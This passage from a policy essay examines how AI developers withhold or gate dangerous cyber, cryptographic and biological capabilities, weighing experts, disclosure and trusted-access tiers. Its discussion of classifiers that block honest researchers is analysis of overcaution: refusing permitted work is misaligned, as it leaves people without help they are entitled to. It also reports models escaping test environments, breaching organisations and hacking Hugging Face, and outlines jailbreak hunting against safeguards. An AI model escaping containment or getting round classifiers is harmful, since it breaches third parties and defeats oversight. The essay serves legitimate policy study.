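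As Fort acknowledged, the test is much easier than the task Mythos Preview had faced, because he had already picked the function out of the whole operating system. After a reader's challenge, he also gave the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and only one of the six he tested correctly classified it as fixed in all three runs. A model that reports flaws in safe code is of limited use to a defender with thousands of files to check.

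AISLE then tried the more realistic task of searching an entire codebase. Its *System Over Model* reports that a program using small models to do this repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw. An outside researcher, clearbluejar, repeated the exercise on about 50 files with two open models. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar found that the models could detect the flaw, but that the system buried it under false alarms until clearbluejar changed how the system worked.

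These experiments weaken the claim that only a withheld model could find such flaws. They provide much less evidence about the ability to turn flaws into attacks, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release. The FreeBSD exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw left room for only about 304, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 separate requests. None of the models Fort asked suggested that method. Several suggested others that he thought plausible but did not test. An attacker with a cheap model in April could probably have found some of the same flaws, but would have needed more skill to exploit them.

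### What attackers have done since

By late summer, many companies besides Anthropic had taken up the idea of a head start. On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter, which OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* reproduces. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread "in the coming months" and urged everyone to use "the defenders' window" before then, but did not say how long it would last. They mainly proposed giving more defenders access to capable AI, along with money and practical help, starting with essential services such as hospitals and water utilities. They also wanted governments to expand trusted access faster. Some signatories sell the tools they were recommending, but the slow pace of open-source repairs is independent evidence that defenders need help.

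The letter followed a summer in which developers themselves had caused some of the harm. *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) describes models escaping from test environments and breaching several organisations. Withholding a model from the public does not prevent such accidents, because the developer is still running it.

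Attacks by other people were slower to change. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) in August that the number of published vulnerabilities had risen sharply, but the number that attackers used was not growing year over year. On 3 November, the chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on computer security, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws.

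Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC explained that attackers were combining ready-made hacking frameworks with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The two accounts are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses more quickly and had not yet made much use of newly discovered ones.

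Nobody knows how many attacks would have followed an open release of Mythos Preview in April, so none of this evidence measures what withholding it achieved. The quiet spring and summer could mean that the restriction worked, that criminals were slow to adopt AI, or that they had enough old weaknesses to exploit without needing new ones. The autumn attacks that relied on cheap open models would probably have happened whatever Anthropic did, so withholding one company's best model does not protect organisations that leave old weaknesses open. But these attacks also show that criminals adopt AI tools once these become cheap and available, which makes it more likely that they would have used an unguarded Mythos Preview.

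Anthropic's ledger may eventually allow a partial test. For each flaw, the company publishes a dated code derived from a full description, which it keeps secret until later. If attackers start using a flaw that the company recorded months earlier and nobody patched, then defenders had a head start on that flaw and failed to use it. Many such cases would suggest that withholding the capability gained time without preventing much harm.

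Meanwhile, AI models' cyber capability keeps growing. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have solved AISI's hardest simulation, in which the testers had planted no flaw. On 1 December, the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet. Defenders have to gain any head start again for these newer skills.

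### The unilateralist's curse

Another company could have cancelled the benefit of Anthropic's caution by releasing an equivalent model without safeguards. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When several parties can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on its own estimate of whether the step is good, the most optimistic party decides for all of them. A group of careful, well-meaning people will therefore take harmful steps more often than its typical member would alone.

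Suppose five developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if released, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 41%. With ten developers it would be about 65%, so the risk grows as training becomes cheaper and more companies reach the same capability.

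The calculation assumes that one release is enough to cause the harm. This is nearly true of open weights but less true of a hosted model, which the developer can still restrict. It also assumes that all five have the capability at the same time. In May 2026, only two companies were known to have something close to Mythos Preview's skills, and both kept the unguarded versions from the public.

The least realistic assumption is that developers err independently. They read the same research, hire from the same pool and use many of the same tests, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If their errors were perfectly correlated, all five would release together or not at all, and the chance of a wrongful release would fall back to 10%. If they shared one judgement half the time and judged separately the other half, it would be about 25%. Correlation makes it less likely that any developer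 errs, but when one does, the others tend to make the same mistake, leaving no cautious developer to compare them with. Competition also links their decisions, because once one company has released a capability, the others have much less reason to hold it back.

Developers can also make the opposite error and withhold something that would have done more good than harm. If each of the five has an independent 10% chance of wrongly withholding a useful capability, all five will do so only once in 100,000 cases, so the public will almost always get it from at least one of them. The following figures show how a rule requiring the developers to agree before any release would change this, assuming that each developer independently errs 10% of the time in either direction.

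| Who must favour release | Chance that a harmful capability gets out | Chance that a useful capability stays locked up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority decisions do well in this example because independent errors tend to cancel out. If the errors were perfectly correlated, every figure in the table would be 10%, and consulting the other developers would not help. In that case, an outside reviewer would help only if their mistakes differed from the developers' mistakes.

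Anthropic may have been too cautious about some users of Mythos Preview and not cautious enough about others. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that limiting access to about fifty companies leaves out people who know specialised systems, such as researchers who work on medical devices or industrial controls. An attacker with such expertise could use a model like Mythos to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would not know to look for. The essay therefore favours broader, structured access for academics and specialists. The harm from leaving them out is hard to see. Investigators may be able to trace a successful attack to a model released too early, but nobody counts the flaws that went unfound because the right specialist had no access.

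## Who is an expert on the danger of a capability

Supporters of developer control argue that the people who built and tested a model, along with the specialists they consult, know its dangers best. But how dangerous a capability is depends on the model, how vulnerable the potential targets are, whether anyone would try to attack them, and how often such attempts end in disaster. Hardly anyone is an expert on all of these.

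### Four kinds of knowledge

Developers know their models, but Jack Clark conceded that OpenAI's team misjudged when and how badly people would misuse models like GPT-2. The team's tests of how well GPT-2 wrote fake news could not show whether propagandists wanted a machine for the job or were content with cheap human writers.

Cryptographers, virologists and power engineers can understand the field a capability would affect without knowing how attackers behave. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson examined how criminals had stolen money through cash machines. The banks' system designers had prepared for opponents who would break their codes, but most of the thefts he studied exploited careless design and bad management. Knowledge of a field can also be very narrow. For the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), SecureBio and its partners gave virologists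 questions about practical laboratory problems in their own specialities. The virologists averaged only about 22%, even though they could look things up online.

Intelligence analysts and security firms know how attackers behave, but may misjudge the technology. US intelligence analysts had spent years studying how Iraq hid its weapons programmes. In 2002 the CIA and most other US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely meant for ordinary rockets, and after the invasion investigators found that the specialists had been right.

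Superforecasters are people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US nonprofit, asked superforecasters and subject experts when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. It happened in 2025. Skill at forecasting did not make up for knowing little about the models, and even the experts, who knew more, predicted a date five years too late.

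Suppose a developer is considering whether to release a model that can attack the computers controlling a power grid. Analysts who follow hackers think there is a 20% chance that a capable group would try within a year. The developer's testers think the model would give such a group a 50% chance of getting into the control system. Grid engineers think an intruder there would have a 20% chance of causing a long blackout before the operators switched to backup equipment. The chance of a long blackout is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2%. A forecaster would compare this estimate with past attacks. Hackers cut off power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but only for hours.

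The testers are essential, because the estimate would fall to zero if they found that the model lacked the capability. But once they have established that the capability is real, most of the remaining uncertainty is about other factors. If the testers became certain that the attack would succeed, the estimate would only double, from 2% to 4%. If the analysts had overestimated the hackers' interest tenfold, it would fall to 0.2%. The premise that builders know best is therefore strongest when a model turns out to be harmless, but when a model is dangerous, it holds only for a group that includes the other specialists and listens to them.

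### How well experts forecast AI risk

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the institute asked them to assume that AI models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect such abilities until after 2030.

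The institute and SecureBio checked the virology forecast by comparing existing models with teams of virologists. They found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had probably already matched a top team. By their own estimates, the experts should have put the current risk at about 1.5%, not 0.3%. They underestimated the risk because they didn't know what the models could do, which is good evidence that biologists need developers' test results.

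The 1.5% figure itself is much harder to check. The chance of getting through ten years without such an epidemic is about 86% if that figure is right, and about 97% if the right figure is 0.3%. Ten years without one would therefore be weak evidence for either figure over the other, and the alternative is to learn from an epidemic, which nobody wants.

Researchers can test some of the steps in between. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the research organisation Active Site had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. Some used AI models and others had only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the trial does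 not support the idea that a model that outscores virologists on written questions can turn a beginner into a virologist. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for today's models.

Experts disagree more about larger catastrophes and have less evidence to rely on. The 2022 tournament included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who spent months exchanging arguments and could win prizes for persuasive ones. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's forecasts for the first few years. Neither group had been clearly more accurate overall, and people who did well on the short-term questions did not share a view of the long-term risk. Past accuracy would therefore have given an outsider very little help in settling the eightfold disagreement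 about extinction.

### How much evidence is enough

Even a group that agreed on the probabilities might disagree about what to do. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

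A simple rule for release decisions is to withhold a capability if p × H exceeds B. Here p is the probability that releasing the capability leads to a harm that would not otherwise have happened, H is the size of that harm, and B is the benefit of release, measured in the same units as H.

In the power-grid example, p is 2%. If B is 1, an assessor who puts H at 100 gets 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is more than 1, and withholds the capability. Another assessor, who puts H at 30, gets 0.6 and releases it. Both have read the same test results and believe the same forecast. The first would withhold whenever p is above 1%, the second only when it is above about 3.3%. Better evidence or more expertise about p would bring them to the same decision only if it moved their estimate of p outside that range.

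The biorisk study gives an idea of how safeguards could do what argument cannot. Its experts thought that two measures together, safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the yearly risk down from 1.5% to 0.4%. Compared with the original 0.3%, the added risk would fall from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1. With an added risk of 1.2 points, the two assessors still disagree, because they get 1.2 and 0.36. At 0.1 points they get 0.1 and 0.03, and both release. (The experts were estimating the effect of AI models in general, so the figures can't decide any single release.)

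Expertise is most useful for estimating p, the probability of harm. It also helps with H, the size of the harm, since an engineer can estimate how many homes would lose power and for how long. But someone still has to decide how a blackout compares with a theft of medical records, or whether a small chance of a million deaths is worse than the certainty of a few. B, the benefit, raises similar questions, especially when the people who would benefit from a release are not those who would suffer from its misuse. Training in virology or software engineering gives no special authority on these questions.

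The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the value judgments to whoever makes the decision. On this view, the developer would publish p and somebody else would supply H and B. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence supports that number.

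Heather Douglas took the objection further in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that such judgements come up throughout research, long before anyone states a result. In one of her examples, a study of rats fed the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists who looked at the same liver slides disagreed about which showed cancer. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as cancerous will raise more false alarms but miss fewer real dangers.

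Testers of AI models have to make the same kind of choice. A model that fails to break a system in ten attempts may succeed on the thousandth, so someone has to decide when to stop trying and report that the model lacks the ability. A company eager to release may stop sooner than a worried outsider would, and the two will report different values of p even if both are honest. Jeffrey's advice is still useful, because a developer can state how many attempts it made and how it scored them. Others can then judge whether it stopped too early, which they can't do if the developer keeps the work secret.

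### One finding published and one withheld

In late 2026 Anthropic published one set of findings about public-key cryptography and, together with OpenAI, withheld another. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact set up a secret code over an open line. It protects web traffic and bank transfers, and relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve methods depend on a different problem. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve both. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore adopted post-quantum standards meant to resist such a machine. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

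On 30 November Anthropic published an algorithm that solves some of the problems behind these two standards faster than known methods, but only for very large keys, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the company had shown the results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 outside experts. The panel published its verdict on the same day as the results, in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a large quantum computer and, even against the smallest versions of the standards, far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need much less computation, and even they are far from practical.

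The panel was interested in how the number of steps in the attack grows. Each part of the lattice has a size, n, and the number of parts is called the rank. For a fixed rank, the attack takes n^O(log n) steps, so the exponent grows only with the logarithm of n. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas an attack exponential in n would go from 2^256 to 2^512. The constants matter a great deal in practice, which is why the real attack takes far more than 2^64 steps. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n at 256 and become more secure by adding parts, so the slower growth doesn't apply to them directly. The panel expected improvements to the attack soon but could not say whether they would make the standards easier to break.

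The panel's members could say all this because they had the mathematics. They used AI models to improve the attack and estimate the resources it would need, and they gave their assumptions. Others then drew their own conclusions. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) agreed that there was no immediate threat but recommended more use of hash-based cryptography, which condenses data into short digital fingerprints and has less regular structure for an AI to exploit. He has a stake in hash-based cryptography because he runs StarkWare and co-invented a proof system that he presents as part of his work on hash functions. Readers who suspect him of bias can compare his argument with the panel's.

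The US government made the other finding public on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

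Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, pointed out that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the discoveries break the affected standards completely or only weaken them.

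Cryptographers had to look for clues in the government's advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are used across the internet, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA might remain usable for a while. He based this on which methods the NSA had told operators to remove and which it would still tolerate. But Matishak and Martin note that the NSA never calls the methods to be removed broken in its guidance, and that none of them had been approved for such networks anyway. The NSA could have listed them for that reason alone.

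People with better connections did not agree either. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed. He wrote that it was "a big deal" and that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) says that Prince then backed away from this and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack found unclear. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice, while Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that a standard curve called P-256 was broken. Cryptographers, however, use "broken" for attacks that may be far from practical.

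### Choosing between experts

Someone running a hospital's computers now has to decide whom to believe without being able to judge the mathematics. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman identified five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose reasonably between experts who disagree.

The layperson can listen to the experts' arguments and, even without following the details, may notice that one expert keeps answering objections and the other doesn't. The layperson can also check how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman warned that this number is weak evidence if the others have simply adopted one person's opinion. A thousand followers who would repeat whatever their teacher said provide no more evidence than the teacher does.

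A layperson can also consider how qualified the experts are, based on the judgment of other specialists and, in part, on degrees and appointments. They can ask whether an expert has something to gain from being believed. The remaining evidence is the experts' track record, which Goldman thought might be the best kind. For example, a layperson can't calculate the date of an eclipse but can check on the day whether the astronomer was right.

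| Goldman's evidence | The published lattice results | The withheld weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments | Anthropic's papers and CIRG's reply are public | Hidden; outsiders can argue only about the official advice |
| Agreement of others | Experts could check the mathematics for themselves | Agencies and companies agree, but few have said what they checked |
| Qualifications | Outside reviewers have public careers | Known for a few spokespeople; most of those briefed are unnamed |
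| Interests | Partly visible | Partly visible |
| Track record | Others can compare the panel's forecast with later attacks | Some past cases, often revealed decades later |

Secrecy does the most damage to the first two. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's call to change cryptography, but they could have done so without seeing the new attack, because the advice is good either way. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". This is more informative because he vouched for the result itself. But the NSA had briefed his agency, and the public does not know whether British mathematicians checked the proof or relied on American ones. The best evidence of independent agreement is that researchers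 at two competing companies each found weaknesses, though they have not said whether the weaknesses were the same.

The hospital can still look at the experts' interests, but every side has some. AI companies gain prestige from powerful models. The NSA is supposed to protect American communications and also to read foreign ones, so it might gain from keeping a weakness quiet. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, but only people with access to classified information can answer that. Because the hospital has reason to suspect every side, looking at interests doesn't help it choose one expert over another.

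The NSA's track record supports both trust and distrust. In the 1970s it took part in the design of DES, a US encryption standard, and outsiders suspected it of hiding a weakness in some unexplained parts of the cipher. Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method of attack that those parts resisted unusually well. IBM, which designed the cipher, later confirmed that it had known of the attack in 1974 and kept quiet at the agency's request. But the NSA had also favoured a short key, which critics rightly thought too easy to guess. In 2013, leaked documents led many cryptographers to conclude that the agency had put a back door into another standard, a random number generator called Dual EC, and NIST withdrew it. In both cases, outsiders had to decide whether to trust the agency years before they could judge what it had done.

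A developer could show that it can break encryption without revealing its method. An outsider would pick a public key at random and ask for the matching private key, which anyone can check in an instant. The developer could pass this test only if it had a practical attack, and it probably doesn't. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. An attack that needs too much computing power to run can't be demonstrated this way, even if the mathematics is sound, so someone has to read the proof.

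### The reasons for secrecy

The developers have good reasons not to publish that proof. Maintainers can patch a browser flaw within days, but no patch can fix a mathematical weakness, so every bank, phone maker and hospital that uses the method has to switch to another one. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have known about the problem for longer than almost anyone, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order in June gave federal agencies until 2035. Criminals and foreign governments could therefore use a published attack for years before everyone was safe from it.

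Changing the encryption method also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later. Those messages are protected only while the adversaries don't have the attack, and each year it stays secret helps if the contents become less important over time.

Even naming the affected algorithm would help attackers, since they would know where to look and that the search would succeed. The companies may also have withheld the dates for the same reason, since the dates might show how much effort the discovery took. If the rule from Rudner's problem applies to publishing the method, H is very large, and B is modest because defenders mostly need to know what to replace and how soon, not how the attack works.

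The public lacks those two facts, however. An organisation with limited staff can't replace everything at once, and would start in a different place if only elliptic curves were weak. The uncertainty also does harm. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the announcement set off a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will hurry the change and break important systems. There is a strong case for hiding the method, but a weaker one for hiding which algorithms are affected, particularly now that rumours have named P-256 and attackers have presumably read them too.

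### Disclosure and the pace of research

The NSA reportedly wanted to restrict the research as well as its publication. According to Geo News, two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work of this kind, its own first access to any significant finding, and limits on what commercial users could do. VandeHei confirms that the administration asked for a pause but found it unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) notes that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI had said in their statement that they were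 strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they had not announced a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research in a 2026 paper, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She calls careful disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if people need time to assess it and prepare, and she welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. But she distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic method because many skilled opponents have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would mean less reason for trust. Mathematics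 also can't be kept inside one country or a few laboratories, so adversaries can still make the same discoveries if legitimate researchers stop.

Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data, as disclosed in the article. A company like that benefits from public confidence in cryptography. But her argument doesn't depend on her authority, and others with different interests have made parts of it. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The two AI companies cited her in their statement, and they also had their own research to defend.

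Officials who fear theft can answer Goldwasser that an adversary unable to find an attack for years might steal it tomorrow from a company that had found it, and AI companies guard their own secrets. In that case, research by Americans would hasten the harm. The case for a pause therefore depends on whether adversaries are more likely to steal an attack or discover it themselves. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that discovery is not very hard for anyone with a strong enough model. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If those estimates are right, a long pause would use up most of the time in which defenders could learn of further weaknesses first. A short pause to tighten security around the findings would be easier to defend, and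 Goldwasser's argument counts less against it.

Security clearances would also change who counts as an expert, because a government gives them to people it trusts, who are not always the people who know most. AI companies employ specialists from all over the world, and Reuters' other source said that some non-American cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work once it was classified. The NSA has many mathematicians and knows a lot about attackers, but a review confined to cleared staff would exclude some of the people best able to find a mistake in the proof.

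Before publishing its lattice results, Anthropic gave outside cryptographers two weeks with the work, and they told the public how serious it was. A similar panel could examine the withheld weaknesses in confidence and publish its judgement of their severity without revealing the method. Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and then allowed to talk. As he understands it, those who know the details now are sworn to secrecy. CIRG asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. That would help with Douglas's problem, because a system that survived a year of attempts deserves more trust than one that a model tried to break for an afternoon. Attackers could also use these reports to rule out systems that aren't worth their time.

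## Who qualifies for access to a restricted model

The case for letting developers decide depends partly on whether they can tell people who would use a dangerous capability safely from people who would not. They often can't tell from the request alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user could be an engineer who wants to fix the code or a thief who has copied it. In February OpenAI therefore began checking users' identities as well as their requests, and Anthropic runs a similar programme.

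### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI started with identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only scheme for teams that wanted more permissive models. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for advanced work such as building exploits.

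Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October. Defense Access covers jobs such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access covers writing exploits and doing penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

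Applicants to either company describe their security work and what they want the model for. The company then checks their identity. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for a legal name, address and business registration number. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes similar checks at OpenAI, including the "know your customer" checks that banks use.

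For riskier work, Anthropic also wants evidence of skill and authority. A company's in-house testers must document the company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. They must also show professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews.

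Approval covers only certain uses. Anthropic lets participants use the model on their own code and systems, but they must apply separately before using it for clients. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and forbids reselling access.

Participants also accept more monitoring. Anthropic normally keeps their data to check for misuse, and people review what its automated systems flag. Under the terms OpenAI used in August, a customer is responsible for everything done with its login details and must report suspected misuse and any change to the information in its application.

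Either company can end the arrangement. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's terms go further, allowing it to suspend a customer without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary to protect its services or business. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

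The programmes for biology depend even more on institutions. OpenAI offers its general models to vetted organisations (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). Approved organisations and laboratories at US universities can apply for a more specialised model (*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). OpenAI also looks at an institution's biosafety and security controls (*Life Science Research Special Access Program*). Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September.

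### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic has to vet only the people who want what Fable blocks. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with classifiers to detect requests about computer security, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. If a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

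This works only if people can't get round the classifiers. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would defeat the safeguards on any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a short test. If someone found one, every Fable user who learned the trick would have something close to Mythos without applying for it.

The safeguards block honest users' requests when they look dangerous. Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and it is an average across all users. A biologist would have triggered the classifiers constantly, even if a novelist never did, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. Silicon Canals complained that Fable could not explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein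 that causes brain disease) without handing the question to the weaker model. It quoted Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, as admitting that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

In August Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, which sends some questions from Fable 5 to a weaker model, and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The change mostly helped students, patients and doctors. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable remained unusable for professional biology research.

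Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the September release, gave a second figure. It reported that programmers using Claude Code would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the security safeguards. Elsewhere it described this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different claim. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let everyone use Fable to look for software flaws. The classifiers may also have become more accurate, but the percentage doesn't show by how much, and a relative drop doesn't show how many honest requests are still blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's safeguards would still block some harmless uses and remained more likely to intervene than those of Opus 5, its less capable model.

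OpenAI measured refusals more directly in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) by giving its models advanced security requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them without Daybreak Blue and 2.0% with it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

Refusing a stranger 98.5% of the time may be sensible, but nearly all of those refusals are mistakes when the person asking is a tester whose client has authorised the attack. For this kind of work, Daybreak Blue is barely better than no approval. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

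OpenAI has since become stricter with its newest models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported in September that the company would initially limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work. For the latest versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Daybreak Red reduces refusals, and individuals can't apply for it.

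Anthropic has moved in the other direction. In September it offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. It released Mythos 5.2 in November, and by late autumn verified individuals with Defense Access could use it for the work that tier allows. Neither company gives a rate of mistaken blocks for the November models in its access rules.

### Promoting, managing or denying access

Differential access is a strategy of choosing who can use a capability so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. A developer first assesses how dangerous the capability is, then decides which defenders it most wants to help and judges whether they could use the capability securely. Depending on the answers, it promotes access, manages it, or denies it by default. These policies might apply to exploit writing as follows.

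| What the model can do | Policy | Who gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduce attacks already found in free hacking tools | Promote access | Everyone, with subsidies and training for poorly protected organisations |
| Turn a newly published patch into a working attack within hours | Manage access | Verified testers, with monitoring and limits on what they may attack |
| Find unknown flaws and combine them to take over a well-defended system | Deny by default | A few organisations, or only the developer, which tests other people's systems for them |

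Anthropic's current rules resemble this scheme. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws. An organisation with Red Team Access can have up to 75 people writing exploits, and one with Specialized Access can have up to 25 people testing critical systems.

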